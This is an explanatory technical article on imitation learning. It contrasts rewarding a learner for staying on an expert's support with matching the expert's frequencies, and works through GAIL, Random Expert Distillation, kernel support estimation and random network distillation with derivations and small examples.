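# Support estimation versus full distribution matching in imitation learning

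## What is the difference between copying an expert's support and copying its frequencies?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. The expert can be a person steering a robot arm by hand, or another program that already does the task well. Engineers use imitation learning where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a numerical score, or reward, for it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give robotic grasping as an example, because demonstrating a grasp is simple but designing a reward that produces good grasps can be hard.

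A learner can copy the support of an expert's distribution, meaning which actions the expert ever takes in which situations, or it can copy the frequencies, meaning how often the expert does each of those things. A learner that copies the frequencies exactly also copies the support, but a learner can stay within the support and still behave very differently from the expert.

Many of the best-known algorithms try to match the expert's frequencies, an approach called distribution matching. In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) proposed rewarding the learner for staying on the expert's support instead. A related method, disagreement-regularised imitation learning, rewards the learner for staying where several models trained to imitate the expert agree.

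### The setting

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the learner picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

Each state-action pair also has a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. These weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which serves as an effective horizon of 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees its rewards and adjusts its policy by trial and error to maximize their discounted sum.

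In imitation learning, the learner never sees the reward. It has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the expert's actions in them. The relevant setting for support rewards is the one in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), where the learner cannot ask the expert for more examples but can act in the environment and observe where its actions lead. Researchers use the true reward to grade the finished policy.

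Comparing a learner with an expert requires a record of what each of them does over a whole run. The occupancy measure is such a record. In the normalised form that Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, use, it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right].$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that a learner following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The whole expression is the share of the policy's time that goes to the pair $(s,a)$, with later steps discounted. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares sum to one. (Ho and Ermon leave the factor out, so their version sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

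The discounted reward of a policy is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure do equally well under any reward function. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy reaches, because dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in state $s$ gives $\pi(a|s)$. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert in every state the expert visits.

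Write $\rho_E$ for the expert's occupancy measure. The expert's support is the set of pairs to which it gives any weight, however small:

$$\operatorname{supp}(\rho_E) = \{(s,a) : \rho_E(s,a) > 0\}.$$

With continuous actions a single pair usually has probability zero, and the support is then the smallest closed set that holds all of the probability. The simplest support reward is an indicator, which Wang and colleagues use to motivate their method:

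$$r_E(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \in \operatorname{supp}(\rho_E) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The support is a set of state-action pairs, so if the expert never enters a state, no action in that state is in the support. For example, if the demonstration driver never leaves the road, even sensible steering on the verge has a reward of 0.

Closeness in frequency needs a distance between distributions. A standard choice is total variation distance, which *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) defines for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a finite set as

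$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x)-Q(x)| = \max_{\text{events } X} |P(X)-Q(X)|.$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. The right-hand form, which is easier to picture, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

### Why not simply predict the expert's actions?

Neither kind of copying is the obvious way to use demonstrations. The obvious way is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning: the state is the input, the expert's action is the correct answer, and training looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability,

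$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)\in \text{demonstrations}} \log \pi(a|s).$$

Behavioral cloning needs no interaction with the environment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used in robotics.

The sum's weakness is that it runs only over states the expert visited. When a cloned policy makes a small mistake, it reaches a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is less reliable. Researchers call the result compounding errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound on their effect. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's own states, and each step costs at most 1, then over $T$ steps its total cost can exceed the expert's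 by up to $T^2\epsilon$. With one error in a thousand and 100 steps, that allows an excess of 10, whereas errors that did not compound would add about 0.1. The bound is tight because in some problems the excess does grow with the square of $T$.

Foster and colleagues later analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss above, measuring error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. For a deterministic expert whose policy does not change over time, they found that the shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon, and not at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Their results assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy and is not too complex. For experts that randomise, they showed that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions,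 errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a physically stable system.

One remedy is to ask the expert for more labels. In the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached, and the learner continues training on the enlarged dataset. This isn't possible when the demonstrations are fixed and the expert is no longer available.

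The other remedy is to build a reward from the demonstrations and let the learner practise. Reinforcement learning adds up reward along the whole trajectory, so an action that leads to unfamiliar states is discouraged by the low rewards that follow it. The learner also gets experience of the states it reaches through its own mistakes. Ho and Ermon say that compounding error is not an issue for methods that learn a cost function from the expert, because these methods consider entire trajectories. Support rewards and distribution matching both take this approach, but they differ in what the reward measures.

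### Matching the distribution

Distribution matching aims at $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$, or as near to it as training can get. Ho and Ermon note that exact equality is a poor target when the demonstrations are finite. In a large environment most pairs never occur in the recordings, so a learner that matched the recordings exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs, only because the data ran out. They minimise a smoother measure of difference instead. Their algorithm, GAIL, is the standard case of adversarial imitation, and its objective is

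$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $D$ is a classifier network that maps a state-action pair to a number between 0 and 1. Maximising over $D$ pushes that number towards 1 on the learner's pairs and towards 0 on the expert's, so $D$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. Minimising over $\pi$ treats $\log D$ as a cost and moves the policy towards pairs that look like the expert's. For any given policy the best classifier is $D^* = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. With this classifier and without the last term, the objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants. This divergence is zero only when the two measures are equal, and $D^*$ is then one half on every pair that either of them visits. The last term, with $\lambda \ge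 0$, rewards randomness in the policy, and Ho and Ermon set it to zero in all but one of their nine tasks. Some papers, such as *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), swap the labels so that $D$ is high on the expert's pairs.

Xu and colleagues worked out what closeness of this kind guarantees. For rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the values of learner and expert differ by at most

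$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E).$$

The bound holds for every such reward, including the true one, which the learner never sees. It grows linearly with the effective horizon, while their bound for behavioural cloning grows quadratically. They add that this does not make GAIL better overall, because the two bounds depend on different kinds of error and GAIL still has to make its own error small.

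### One state and four actions

If the expert is deterministic and the actions are discrete, the support contains one action for each state the expert visits. Wang and colleagues start from this case, in which a learner that earns the full indicator reward at every step of every run imitates the expert exactly. If the expert varies its actions in the same state, a learner can match the support without matching the frequencies.

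For example, an environment might have a single state and four actions, each of which returns to that state. The expert picks A with frequency 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01, and never picks D, so its support is A, B and C. Because there is only one state, these frequencies are also the expert's occupancy measure. The table gives the average support reward per step and the total variation distance from the expert for several policies.

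| Policy | Average support reward | Distance from expert |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own mix | 1 | 0 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.10 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1 | 0.57 |
| Always C | 1 | 0.99 |
| A 0.90, B 0.09, D 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always D | 0 | 1 |

For the policy that always picks C, the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.90 + 0.09 + 0.99) = 0.99$. The learner and the expert differ most on the event "the action is C", which has probability 1 for the learner and 0.01 for the expert. So a learner can earn the full support reward while almost always taking the expert's rarest action.

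By contrast, the policy that swaps C for D nearly matches the expert's frequencies but loses a little support reward, because one in a hundred of its actions is D, which the expert never takes. Both aims ultimately exclude D, because its support reward is 0 and a learner that matches the expert exactly never chooses it. The aims differ in how they treat the other three actions.

The relation between the two columns holds in general. A pair drawn from the expert is on the support with probability 1, and a pair drawn from the learner is on it with probability equal to the learner's average support reward. These probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance, so the average support reward is at least $1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. A learner whose frequencies are close to the expert's therefore rarely leaves the support. The policy that always picks C shows that there is no such bound in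 the other direction.

The gap's importance depends on the true reward, which the learner cannot see. If A, B and C are equally good, a learner that always picks C does as well as the expert. If only A is good, with a true reward of 1 against 0 for the others, the expert averages 0.90 per step and the learner gets 0. If only C is good, the learner earns a hundred times the expert's average reward.

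### A fixed reward against a running comparison

The support depends only on the expert, so a program can estimate it from the demonstrations before the learner takes any steps and turn the estimate into a fixed reward. Learning from that reward is a standard reinforcement learning problem, which any suitable algorithm can work on. Wang and colleagues present this as the main attraction of their framework, and they say they do not aim to match the expert exactly.

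A fixed reward cannot make a learner match the expert's frequencies, at least if the learner maximises reward and nothing else. Suppose we assign fixed rewards to A, B, C and D, hoping the learner will choose A, B and C with the expert's frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The learner's average reward is the sum of each action's frequency times its reward. If one action has a higher reward than the others, the best policy is to pick it every time. The expert's mix can be among the best policies only if A, B and C all have the same reward, but then every other mix of the three is equally good, including always choosing C.

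To single out the expert's frequencies, the signal has to depend on the learner's current behaviour, so that an action becomes less attractive when the learner overuses it. GAIL does this with a classifier trained on both the demonstrations and fresh samples of the learner's behaviour. If the learner always picks C, the ideal classifier's output for C is $1/(1+0.01)$, or about 0.99, which marks C as typical of the learner. Its output for A is 0. The cost $\log D$ is therefore far lower for A than for C, although the two actions have the same support reward.

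Arulkumaran and Lillrank sort imitation methods along similar lines, by whether the reward stays fixed and whether it penalises the learner's own distribution. GAIL's reward changes and includes this penalty, while Random Expert Distillation and the disagreement method use fixed rewards without it. Their table also lists Random Expert Distillation as matching the expert's occupancy measure, but "matching" here is looser than having equal frequencies. The method's reward comes from the expert's state-action pairs, but it doesn't require the learner to visit those pairs in the same proportions as the expert.

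The 0-or-1 reward is only an ideal. Demonstrations sample the expert's support but don't show where it ends, and when actions are continuous, a learner exploring at random would almost never find an action with a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore replace this reward with a graded score that is high for actions close to the expert's and falls with distance from them.

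## How does Random Expert Distillation turn demonstrations into a reward?

Random Expert Distillation (RED) needs a score that depends only on the demonstrations, is highest on the expert's support and falls gradually with distance from it. Wang and colleagues found one in support estimation, a branch of statistics that uses a sample to estimate the region that a probability distribution covers. They adapted the calculation so that neural networks can do it.

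### Why the reward has to be graded

In Wang and colleagues' thought experiment, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner chooses from a short list of actions. A reward of 0 or 1 is then enough for the learner to find the expert's action. If the list has four actions, a learner that tries them at random finds the expert's after four tries on average.

With continuous actions, the same reward gives the learner no guidance. Suppose the action is a steering angle, and in a certain state the expert turns the wheel 3.2 degrees. The learner gets 0 for both 3.3 degrees and 40 degrees, so it can't tell from these trials which way to adjust. A useful reward has to be higher at 3.3 degrees than at 40.

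The thought experiment also depends on the expert being predictable. Wang and colleagues note that if an expert takes every possible action at least occasionally, its support can cover all state-action pairs, in which case the reward is the same everywhere.

### Estimating a support with kernels

The statistical method behind RED comes from De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012), in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels*. It starts with a kernel, which is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two points are. In imitation learning each point $x$ is a state-action pair. An example is the Abel kernel,

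$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|}{w}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $w$ sets how quickly it falls.

Each kernel has a feature map $\phi$, which turns every point into a vector in another space, often with infinitely many dimensions. The inner product of two of these vectors is the similarity of the original points, $\langle\phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle = k(x,y)$. The method only uses these inner products, so it never has to compute the vectors themselves.

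The feature map helps because a support can have a complicated shape, such as a curve or several separate patches. In the feature space we can replace that shape with a flat one, the span of the expert's vectors. The span contains every vector that we can make by scaling and adding the expert's vectors, together with the limits of such sums. A kernel separates a set $U$ if the points of $U$ are the only ones whose feature vectors lie in the span of $U$:

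$$x \in U \iff \phi(x) \in \overline{\operatorname{span}}\{\phi(y) : y \in U\}.$$

Points in $U$ always pass this test, but with some kernels, points outside $U$ do too. De Vito and colleagues illustrate this with the linear kernel $k(x,y) = x^\top y$ in the plane, whose feature map sends each point to itself. The test works if the support is a whole line through the origin, because its span is the same line. But a segment of that line also spans the whole line, so if the support is only the segment, the test wrongly accepts points beyond its ends.

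The Abel kernel separates every closed set. Wang and colleagues give its formula but mistakenly call it the Gaussian kernel. The Gaussian kernel squares the distance, and De Vito and colleagues show that it does not separate every closed set. Its feature space contains only very smooth functions, and any of these that is zero throughout a region with volume must be zero everywhere. So if the support contains such a region, the span is the whole feature space and every point passes the test.

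To turn the test into a score, let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the expert's support, so that $P\phi(x)$ is the closest vector to $\phi(x)$ in the span. The difference between the two vectors is the residual, and its squared length is

$$\|(I-P)\phi(x)\|^2 = k(x,x) - \langle \phi(x), P\phi(x)\rangle.$$

With a separating kernel, the residual is zero exactly on the support.

For example, suppose the support is a single pair $x_1$ and we use the Abel kernel with width 1. The squared residual at distance $d$ from $x_1$ is $1 - e^{-2d}$. It is 0 at $x_1$, 0.18 at a distance of 0.1, 0.86 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. A reward that falls as the residual rises can guide a learner with continuous actions towards the support.

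In practice we have only $n$ demonstrated pairs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and have to estimate the projection from them. One of the estimators that De Vito and colleagues analyse is

$$F_n(x) = k_x^\top (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $K$ is the table of similarities between all the demonstrated pairs and $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each of them. The estimate of the squared residual is $1 - F_n(x)$ for a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$. The small positive number $\lambda$ damps directions in which the data hardly vary, where sampling noise would otherwise make the answer unstable. A point counts as part of the support if $F_n(x)$ is at least $1-\tau$, for some small threshold $\tau$.

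De Vito and colleagues proved that this estimated set converges to the true support with probability 1 as $n$ grows. They set $\tau$ so that the estimated set just includes the lowest-scoring training point. The proof requires that the kernel separate the support, that the points come from a compact set (such as a closed and bounded region), and that $\lambda$ shrink slowly enough, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

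It assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of a demonstration are usually very similar. Wang and colleagues also describe a slightly different estimator, which keeps the $m$ main directions of variation in the data and drops the rest. De Vito and colleagues prove convergence for this kind of sharp cut-off, but their proof requires a choice of $m$ that depends on the unknown distribution.

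De Vito and colleagues also tested their estimator on images. After training on 500 handwritten 3s, it had to tell new 3s from 8s without having seen any 8s. Its average score was 0.837 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.784 for a standard density estimator and 0.790 for a one-class support vector machine. Their estimator also came first when trained on 8s instead and on two other pairs of digits, but it narrowly came last of the three on a set of face images.

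### Replacing the kernel with random functions

In the worst case, the time to compute the kernel estimator grows with the cube of the number of data points. Wang and colleagues looked for a version that would work with other models, including neural networks. They picked a random function and trained a second function to predict its values on the expert's data. The predictions should be accurate on the expert's support, so errors can indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

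Suppose the random function $f_\theta$ belongs to the kernel's feature space, which we can also read as a space of functions. We look for a function $f$ that minimises the average of $(f_\theta(x) - f(x))^2$ over pairs drawn from the expert. Many functions may fit perfectly, including $f_\theta$ itself, so we take the one with the smallest norm. That function is the projection $Pf_\theta$, and its error at any point $x$ is

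$$f_\theta(x) - (Pf_\theta)(x) = \langle f_\theta, (I-P)\phi(x)\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of the random function with the residual. The residual is zero on the support, so the error is zero there. Off the support the error is usually nonzero, but it is zero if the residual is perpendicular to $f_\theta$. A single random function can therefore fail to distinguish a point the expert would never visit from points on the support.

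A small example shows how this happens. A driver's state is a single number $s$, and each action consists of a steering value $u$ and an acceleration value $v$. The expert always chooses $u = v = 0$, and the demonstrations cover all values of $s$. The support is then a line through the origin, so a linear kernel can separate it. A random linear function has the form

$$f_\theta(s,u,v) = w_0 s + w_1 u + w_2 v.$$

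Only $s$ varies in the demonstrations, so the smallest-norm function that fits them is $w_0 s$, and its error is $w_1 u + w_2 v$. If the random weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, the error is $u - v$. This is zero for every action with equal steering and acceleration, such as $u = v = 1$, although the expert only takes the action $u = v = 0$.

A second random function with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ has the error $u + v$, which is 2 for the action that the first function missed. Averaging the two squared errors gives

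$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(u-v)^2 + (u+v)^2\right] = u^2 + v^2.$$

This is exactly the squared length of the residual, and it is zero only for the expert's action.

In general, Wang and colleagues show that the squared error, averaged over random functions, is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(f_\theta(x) - (Pf_\theta)(x))^2\right] = \langle (I-P)\phi(x),\, \Sigma\,(I-P)\phi(x)\rangle,$$

where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f_\theta f_\theta^\top]$ is what they call the covariance of the random functions. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the average equals the squared residual and the kernel method's guarantee applies. In the example, the weights on $u$ and $v$ were chosen to make this true.

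If the weights on $v$ were ten times smaller, the average would be $u^2 + 0.01v^2$, and a mistake in acceleration would raise the score only a hundredth as much as an equal mistake in steering. If the weights on $v$ were always zero, mistakes in acceleration would not affect the score. Wang and colleagues say that it is not always clear how to sample functions with identity covariance, so their approach does not have the kernel method's guarantee. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, such as the Abel kernel's, random functions whose squared norm has a finite average can't have this covariance. That average is the sum of the variances in all directions, and since each variance would be 1, the sum would be infinite.

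### The algorithm

RED does the regression with random network distillation (RND), a technique that Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to encourage exploration. A network trained to copy a random network on familiar data tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar data. In exploration, the learner earns a reward for finding large errors. RED reverses this and rewards the learner for keeping the error small. The steps are:

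1. Create a target network with random weights. It takes a state-action pair and outputs $K$ numbers. Its weights never change.
2. Train a predictor network to copy the target's outputs on the demonstrated pairs, by minimising the squared error $L(s,a) = \|f_{\hat\theta}(s,a) - f_\theta(s,a)\|^2$.
3. Define the reward as $r(s,a) = \exp(-\sigma L(s,a))$, where $\sigma$ is a positive number that the user chooses.
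4. Train a policy on this reward with any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues started from a random policy in most of their tasks and from a cloned policy in the others.

After the second step, the reward calculation uses the demonstrations only when the user sets $\sigma$ or adds a penalty for bad endings.

Each of the $K$ outputs stands in for one random function, but this only loosely matches the theory. The outputs usually share the network's hidden layers, so they are not $K$ independent draws. More seriously, gradient descent does not necessarily find the smallest-norm solution. In the driving example, a predictor that had learned $w_1$ and $w_2$ as well as $w_0$ would fit the demonstrations just as well, but its error would be zero for every action, so the reward would be 1 everywhere.

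Wang and colleagues raise this concern and report that standard gradient-based training did not recover the target in their experiments, but the training objective does nothing to prevent that recovery. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025), which builds a different imitation method on random targets, describes the predictor as largely unconstrained outside the support of its training data. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the error is high outside that support.

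The predictor can also take inputs other than state-action pairs. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains it on pairs of successive expert states and uses its error as a reward signal for learning from a fixed dataset.

### Choosing sigma

The exponential turns an error of 0 into a reward of 1, and larger errors into rewards closer to 0. Wang and colleagues choose $\sigma$ so that most demonstrated pairs have rewards close to 1. The table shows the effect for three made-up errors: 0.001 for a typical demonstrated pair, 0.02 for an action slightly different from the expert's, and 0.5 for a very different one.

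| $\sigma$ | Demonstrated pair ($L = 0.001$) | Slightly different ($L = 0.02$) | Very different ($L = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.819 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.135 | below 0.001 |

With $\sigma = 100$, the reward falls so steeply that a learner far from the expert's action gets almost no reward whichever way it moves, much like with a 0-or-1 reward. With $\sigma = 1$, the learner can ignore the expert and still get 60% of the maximum reward. The middle value clearly favors the expert's action while still giving some reward for coming close.

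Wang and colleagues' rule helps avoid values of $\sigma$ that are too high, but not values that are too low. The demonstrated pair scores higher with $\sigma = 1$ than with $\sigma = 10$, and with $\sigma = 0$ every pair would score 1. Tuning $\sigma$ therefore also requires checking that pairs unlike the demonstrations get low rewards, for instance by scoring random actions in the expert's states.

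A good value of $\sigma$ for one network may be wrong for another, because $L$ sums the squared errors of all $K$ outputs. Doubling the number of outputs roughly doubles $L$, and halving $\sigma$ then restores the original reward. Personal Robotics Lab's *RED*, the code for the paper, includes working hyperparameters for the simulated robot tasks.

### A penalty for bad endings

The reward is never negative, so a learner that crashes loses only the rewards it would have earned by driving on. For tasks that can end very badly, Wang and colleagues add a penalty at the last step of an episode if that step is far from the expert's estimated support. They used this penalty in their driving task and say their other tasks did not need it.

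The published formula has a sign error. Wang and colleagues describe $\bar r$ as the average reward over the $N$ demonstrated pairs, but they define it with a minus sign:

$$\bar r = -\,\frac{r(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + r(s_N,a_N)}{N}.$$

The learner then receives an extra $-\sigma_2\bar r$ at the end of an episode only if the reward of the last pair is below $\sigma_3\bar r$, where the user sets $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$. If both are positive, $\sigma_3\bar r$ is negative. The reward of the last pair is always positive, so the condition never holds and the learner never gets a penalty. If the condition did hold, $-\sigma_2\bar r$ would be positive and therefore a bonus. The same minus sign appears in the June 2019 preprint and the conference version.

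The formula works as the text describes if $\bar r$ is the average, without the minus sign. Suppose the average reward on the demonstrations is 0.98, with $\sigma_2 = 10$ and $\sigma_3 = 0.5$. An episode that ends on a pair with a reward below 0.49 then gets a penalty of 9.8, and any other episode gets none.

The penalty doesn't require labeled crashes, because it applies to any ending that looks unlike the demonstrations. This worked in the driving task, where Wang and colleagues found that low-reward situations corresponded well with dangerous ones. In another task, the same rule could penalize a harmless ending that the expert happened not to demonstrate.

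### The autoencoder variant

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that uses an autoencoder instead of random functions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and its error tends to be low on inputs similar to its training data. It fits the same framework, with the coordinates of the input replacing the $K$ random functions. Each output predicts one coordinate, so $K$ is the number of coordinates instead of a free choice.

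In the driving example, the coordinates are $s$, $u$ and $v$. The smallest-norm linear map that reproduces the demonstrations returns $(s, 0, 0)$, so its squared error is $u^2 + v^2$. This is again the squared residual, but obtained without random draws.

An autoencoder can learn to copy every input, which would make the error zero everywhere. Designers often prevent this with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that forces the network to compress its input. Wang and colleagues avoided bottlenecks because randomness in the inputs, or a network too limited to fit the data, can cause errors unrelated to unfamiliarity. They used large networks with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and found that this prevented copying. The linear example suggests why. Copying all three coordinates takes three weights of 1, while reproducing the demonstrations takes only one, so the penalty favours the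 map that fails to reproduce inputs away from the support.

They included the autoencoder to test whether support estimation works as a general approach, or only with random networks.

### A test with two actions

Wang and colleagues first compared the methods on a simple task. At each step, the environment draws a state $s$ uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, and the learner chooses an action $a$ of either $-1$ or $1$. The true reward is $a$ times $s$, so the expert picks the action with the same sign as the state. On average, the expert earns 0.5 per step and a learner that acts at random earns 0.

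They gave each method 5, 10, 50 or 100 expert examples and trained the learner with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for discrete actions. Alongside RED, the autoencoder and GAIL, they tested generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which Kim and Park introduced in 2018. GMMIL also matches distributions, but it compares the average feature vectors of the expert and the learner under a kernel instead of using a classifier.

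RED, the autoencoder and GAIL all reached the expert's performance with every number of examples, including five. RED and the autoencoder did so faster, and Wang and colleagues report that both recovered the correct reward function almost perfectly. GAIL's reward was noisier because its classifier learns to label all of the learner's actions as wrong, even the correct ones. When the classifier network was too large for the task, it gradually overfitted the examples and gave arbitrary rewards near $s = 1$.

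GMMIL was the only method that did not converge to the expert's policy. Its reward function was sometimes wrong, so its performance fluctuated around a lower average, especially with few examples. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is noise in estimating averages from small samples.

Five examples were enough because the task suits support estimation. Suppose the five demonstrated states are $-0.8$, $-0.3$, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reward falls with distance from the nearest demonstrated pair. In a state between $-0.3$ and 0.2, the learner copies the expert's action from whichever of these two states is closer. It switches actions at $-0.05$ instead of 0, so it chooses wrongly only between $-0.05$ and 0. Mistakes there lose very little reward, because the true reward is close to zero for both actions. On average, the learner earns 0.00125 less per step than the expert, who earns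 0.5.

Five examples could still fail by chance. On average, in one sample out of 16, all five states have the same sign, so the demonstrations contain only one of the two actions.

The experiment mainly tests whether a method can estimate a reward. The learner's actions don't affect the next state, so mistakes cannot compound, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. RED did well on most but not all of Wang and colleagues' simulated locomotion and driving tasks, which are harder.

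## What does a random-network prediction error measure?

RED treats a low RND error as a sign that a state-action pair lies on the expert's support. The error could also reflect density (how often the expert visits the pair) or uncertainty (how far the demonstrations leave a network's output for the pair undetermined). The theory best supports interpreting it as uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually low on the support and high far from it, but in practice the error also depends on how often similar pairs appear in the training data, how long the predictor trained and how it generalises.

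### A bonus for novelty

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, aimed to help reinforcement learning agents explore games with rare rewards. If a game has few states, a program can count visits and give the agent a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state it has visited $n$ times. With images as input, most states appear at most once, so simple counts don't help. Burda and colleagues instead used the RND error as the bonus and trained the predictor on the agent's own experience. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with the best earlier methods that didn't use demonstrations or the game's internal state had found about half the rooms. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

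Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error can be high:

- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The quantity it has to predict is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or its network can't represent the answer.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the network can represent.

Of the possible causes of prediction error, only a lack of similar training examples indicates novelty. An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation may get stuck watching television static, which never becomes predictable. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this problem because its target is a fixed function of the input. Designers can also choose a predictor network that can represent the target, but poor training can still raise the error on familiar inputs.

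The scale of the inputs matters too. The target's weights never change, so it can't adapt to its data, and badly scaled inputs can leave its outputs almost constant. Burda and colleagues therefore standardise each input and clip it to $[-5, 5]$. The same problem can arise in RED if, for example, one input is a steering angle in radians and another is a speed in kilometres per hour.

### Why training does not copy the target everywhere

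Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test whether the predictor learns to match the target everywhere, the concern that Wang and colleagues later raised about RED. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images fixed. They then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error was high when the training data contained few examples of that digit and fell as the number grew, so the predictor had not learned to match the target everywhere.

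The driving example from the previous section shows why gradient training can behave this way. The target is $w_0 s + w_1 u + w_2 v$, and the predictor starts as $a_0 s + a_1 u + a_2 v$ with its own random weights. The expert always chooses $u = v = 0$, so changing $a_1$ or $a_2$ has no effect on the training error. Gradient descent corrects $a_0$ and leaves the other two weights where they started. The remaining error is

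$$(a_1 - w_1)u + (a_2 - w_2)v.$$

This is zero for the expert's action and usually not for others.

### The link to uncertainty

If all the weights in this example are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average squared error is $2(u^2+v^2)$. Suppose we train many linear networks from different random starts to predict some quantity from the same demonstrations. After training, their predictions have a variance of $u^2+v^2$, half the average RND error, so they agree only where $u = v = 0$. Such a group of networks is a deep ensemble, and the spread of its predictions is a common measure of uncertainty.

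Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved a similar result for infinitely wide neural networks. Such networks behave like kernel methods. Their kernel is the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, which describes how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. If $\epsilon_0$ is the difference between predictor and target before training, and $X$ is the list of training inputs, the difference after training is

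$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \epsilon_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\epsilon_0(X).$$

Training therefore removes the part of the initial difference that the kernel can infer from the training inputs. The rest stays.

From this, Zanger and colleagues derive

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_\infty(x)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}\left[f_\infty(x)\right],$$

where $f_\infty$ is a trained member of the ensemble and the averages are over random starting weights. One of their statements of the result omits the $\frac{1}{2}$, but its proof divides by two and a later theorem includes the factor.

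Besides infinite width, the result requires the target, the predictor and the ensemble members to have the same architecture and independent, normally distributed starting weights. Training must use the whole of a fixed dataset at every step, with an infinitely small learning rate, and run until it converges.

Zanger and colleagues also show that at infinite width the network's $K$ outputs are independent, even though they share hidden layers. Half the squared error averaged over the $K$ outputs then has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. The error's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/K}$ times its mean, or 141% of the mean with one output, 50% with eight and 12.5% with 128. A predictor with few outputs can therefore easily give an unfamiliar pair a low error by chance.

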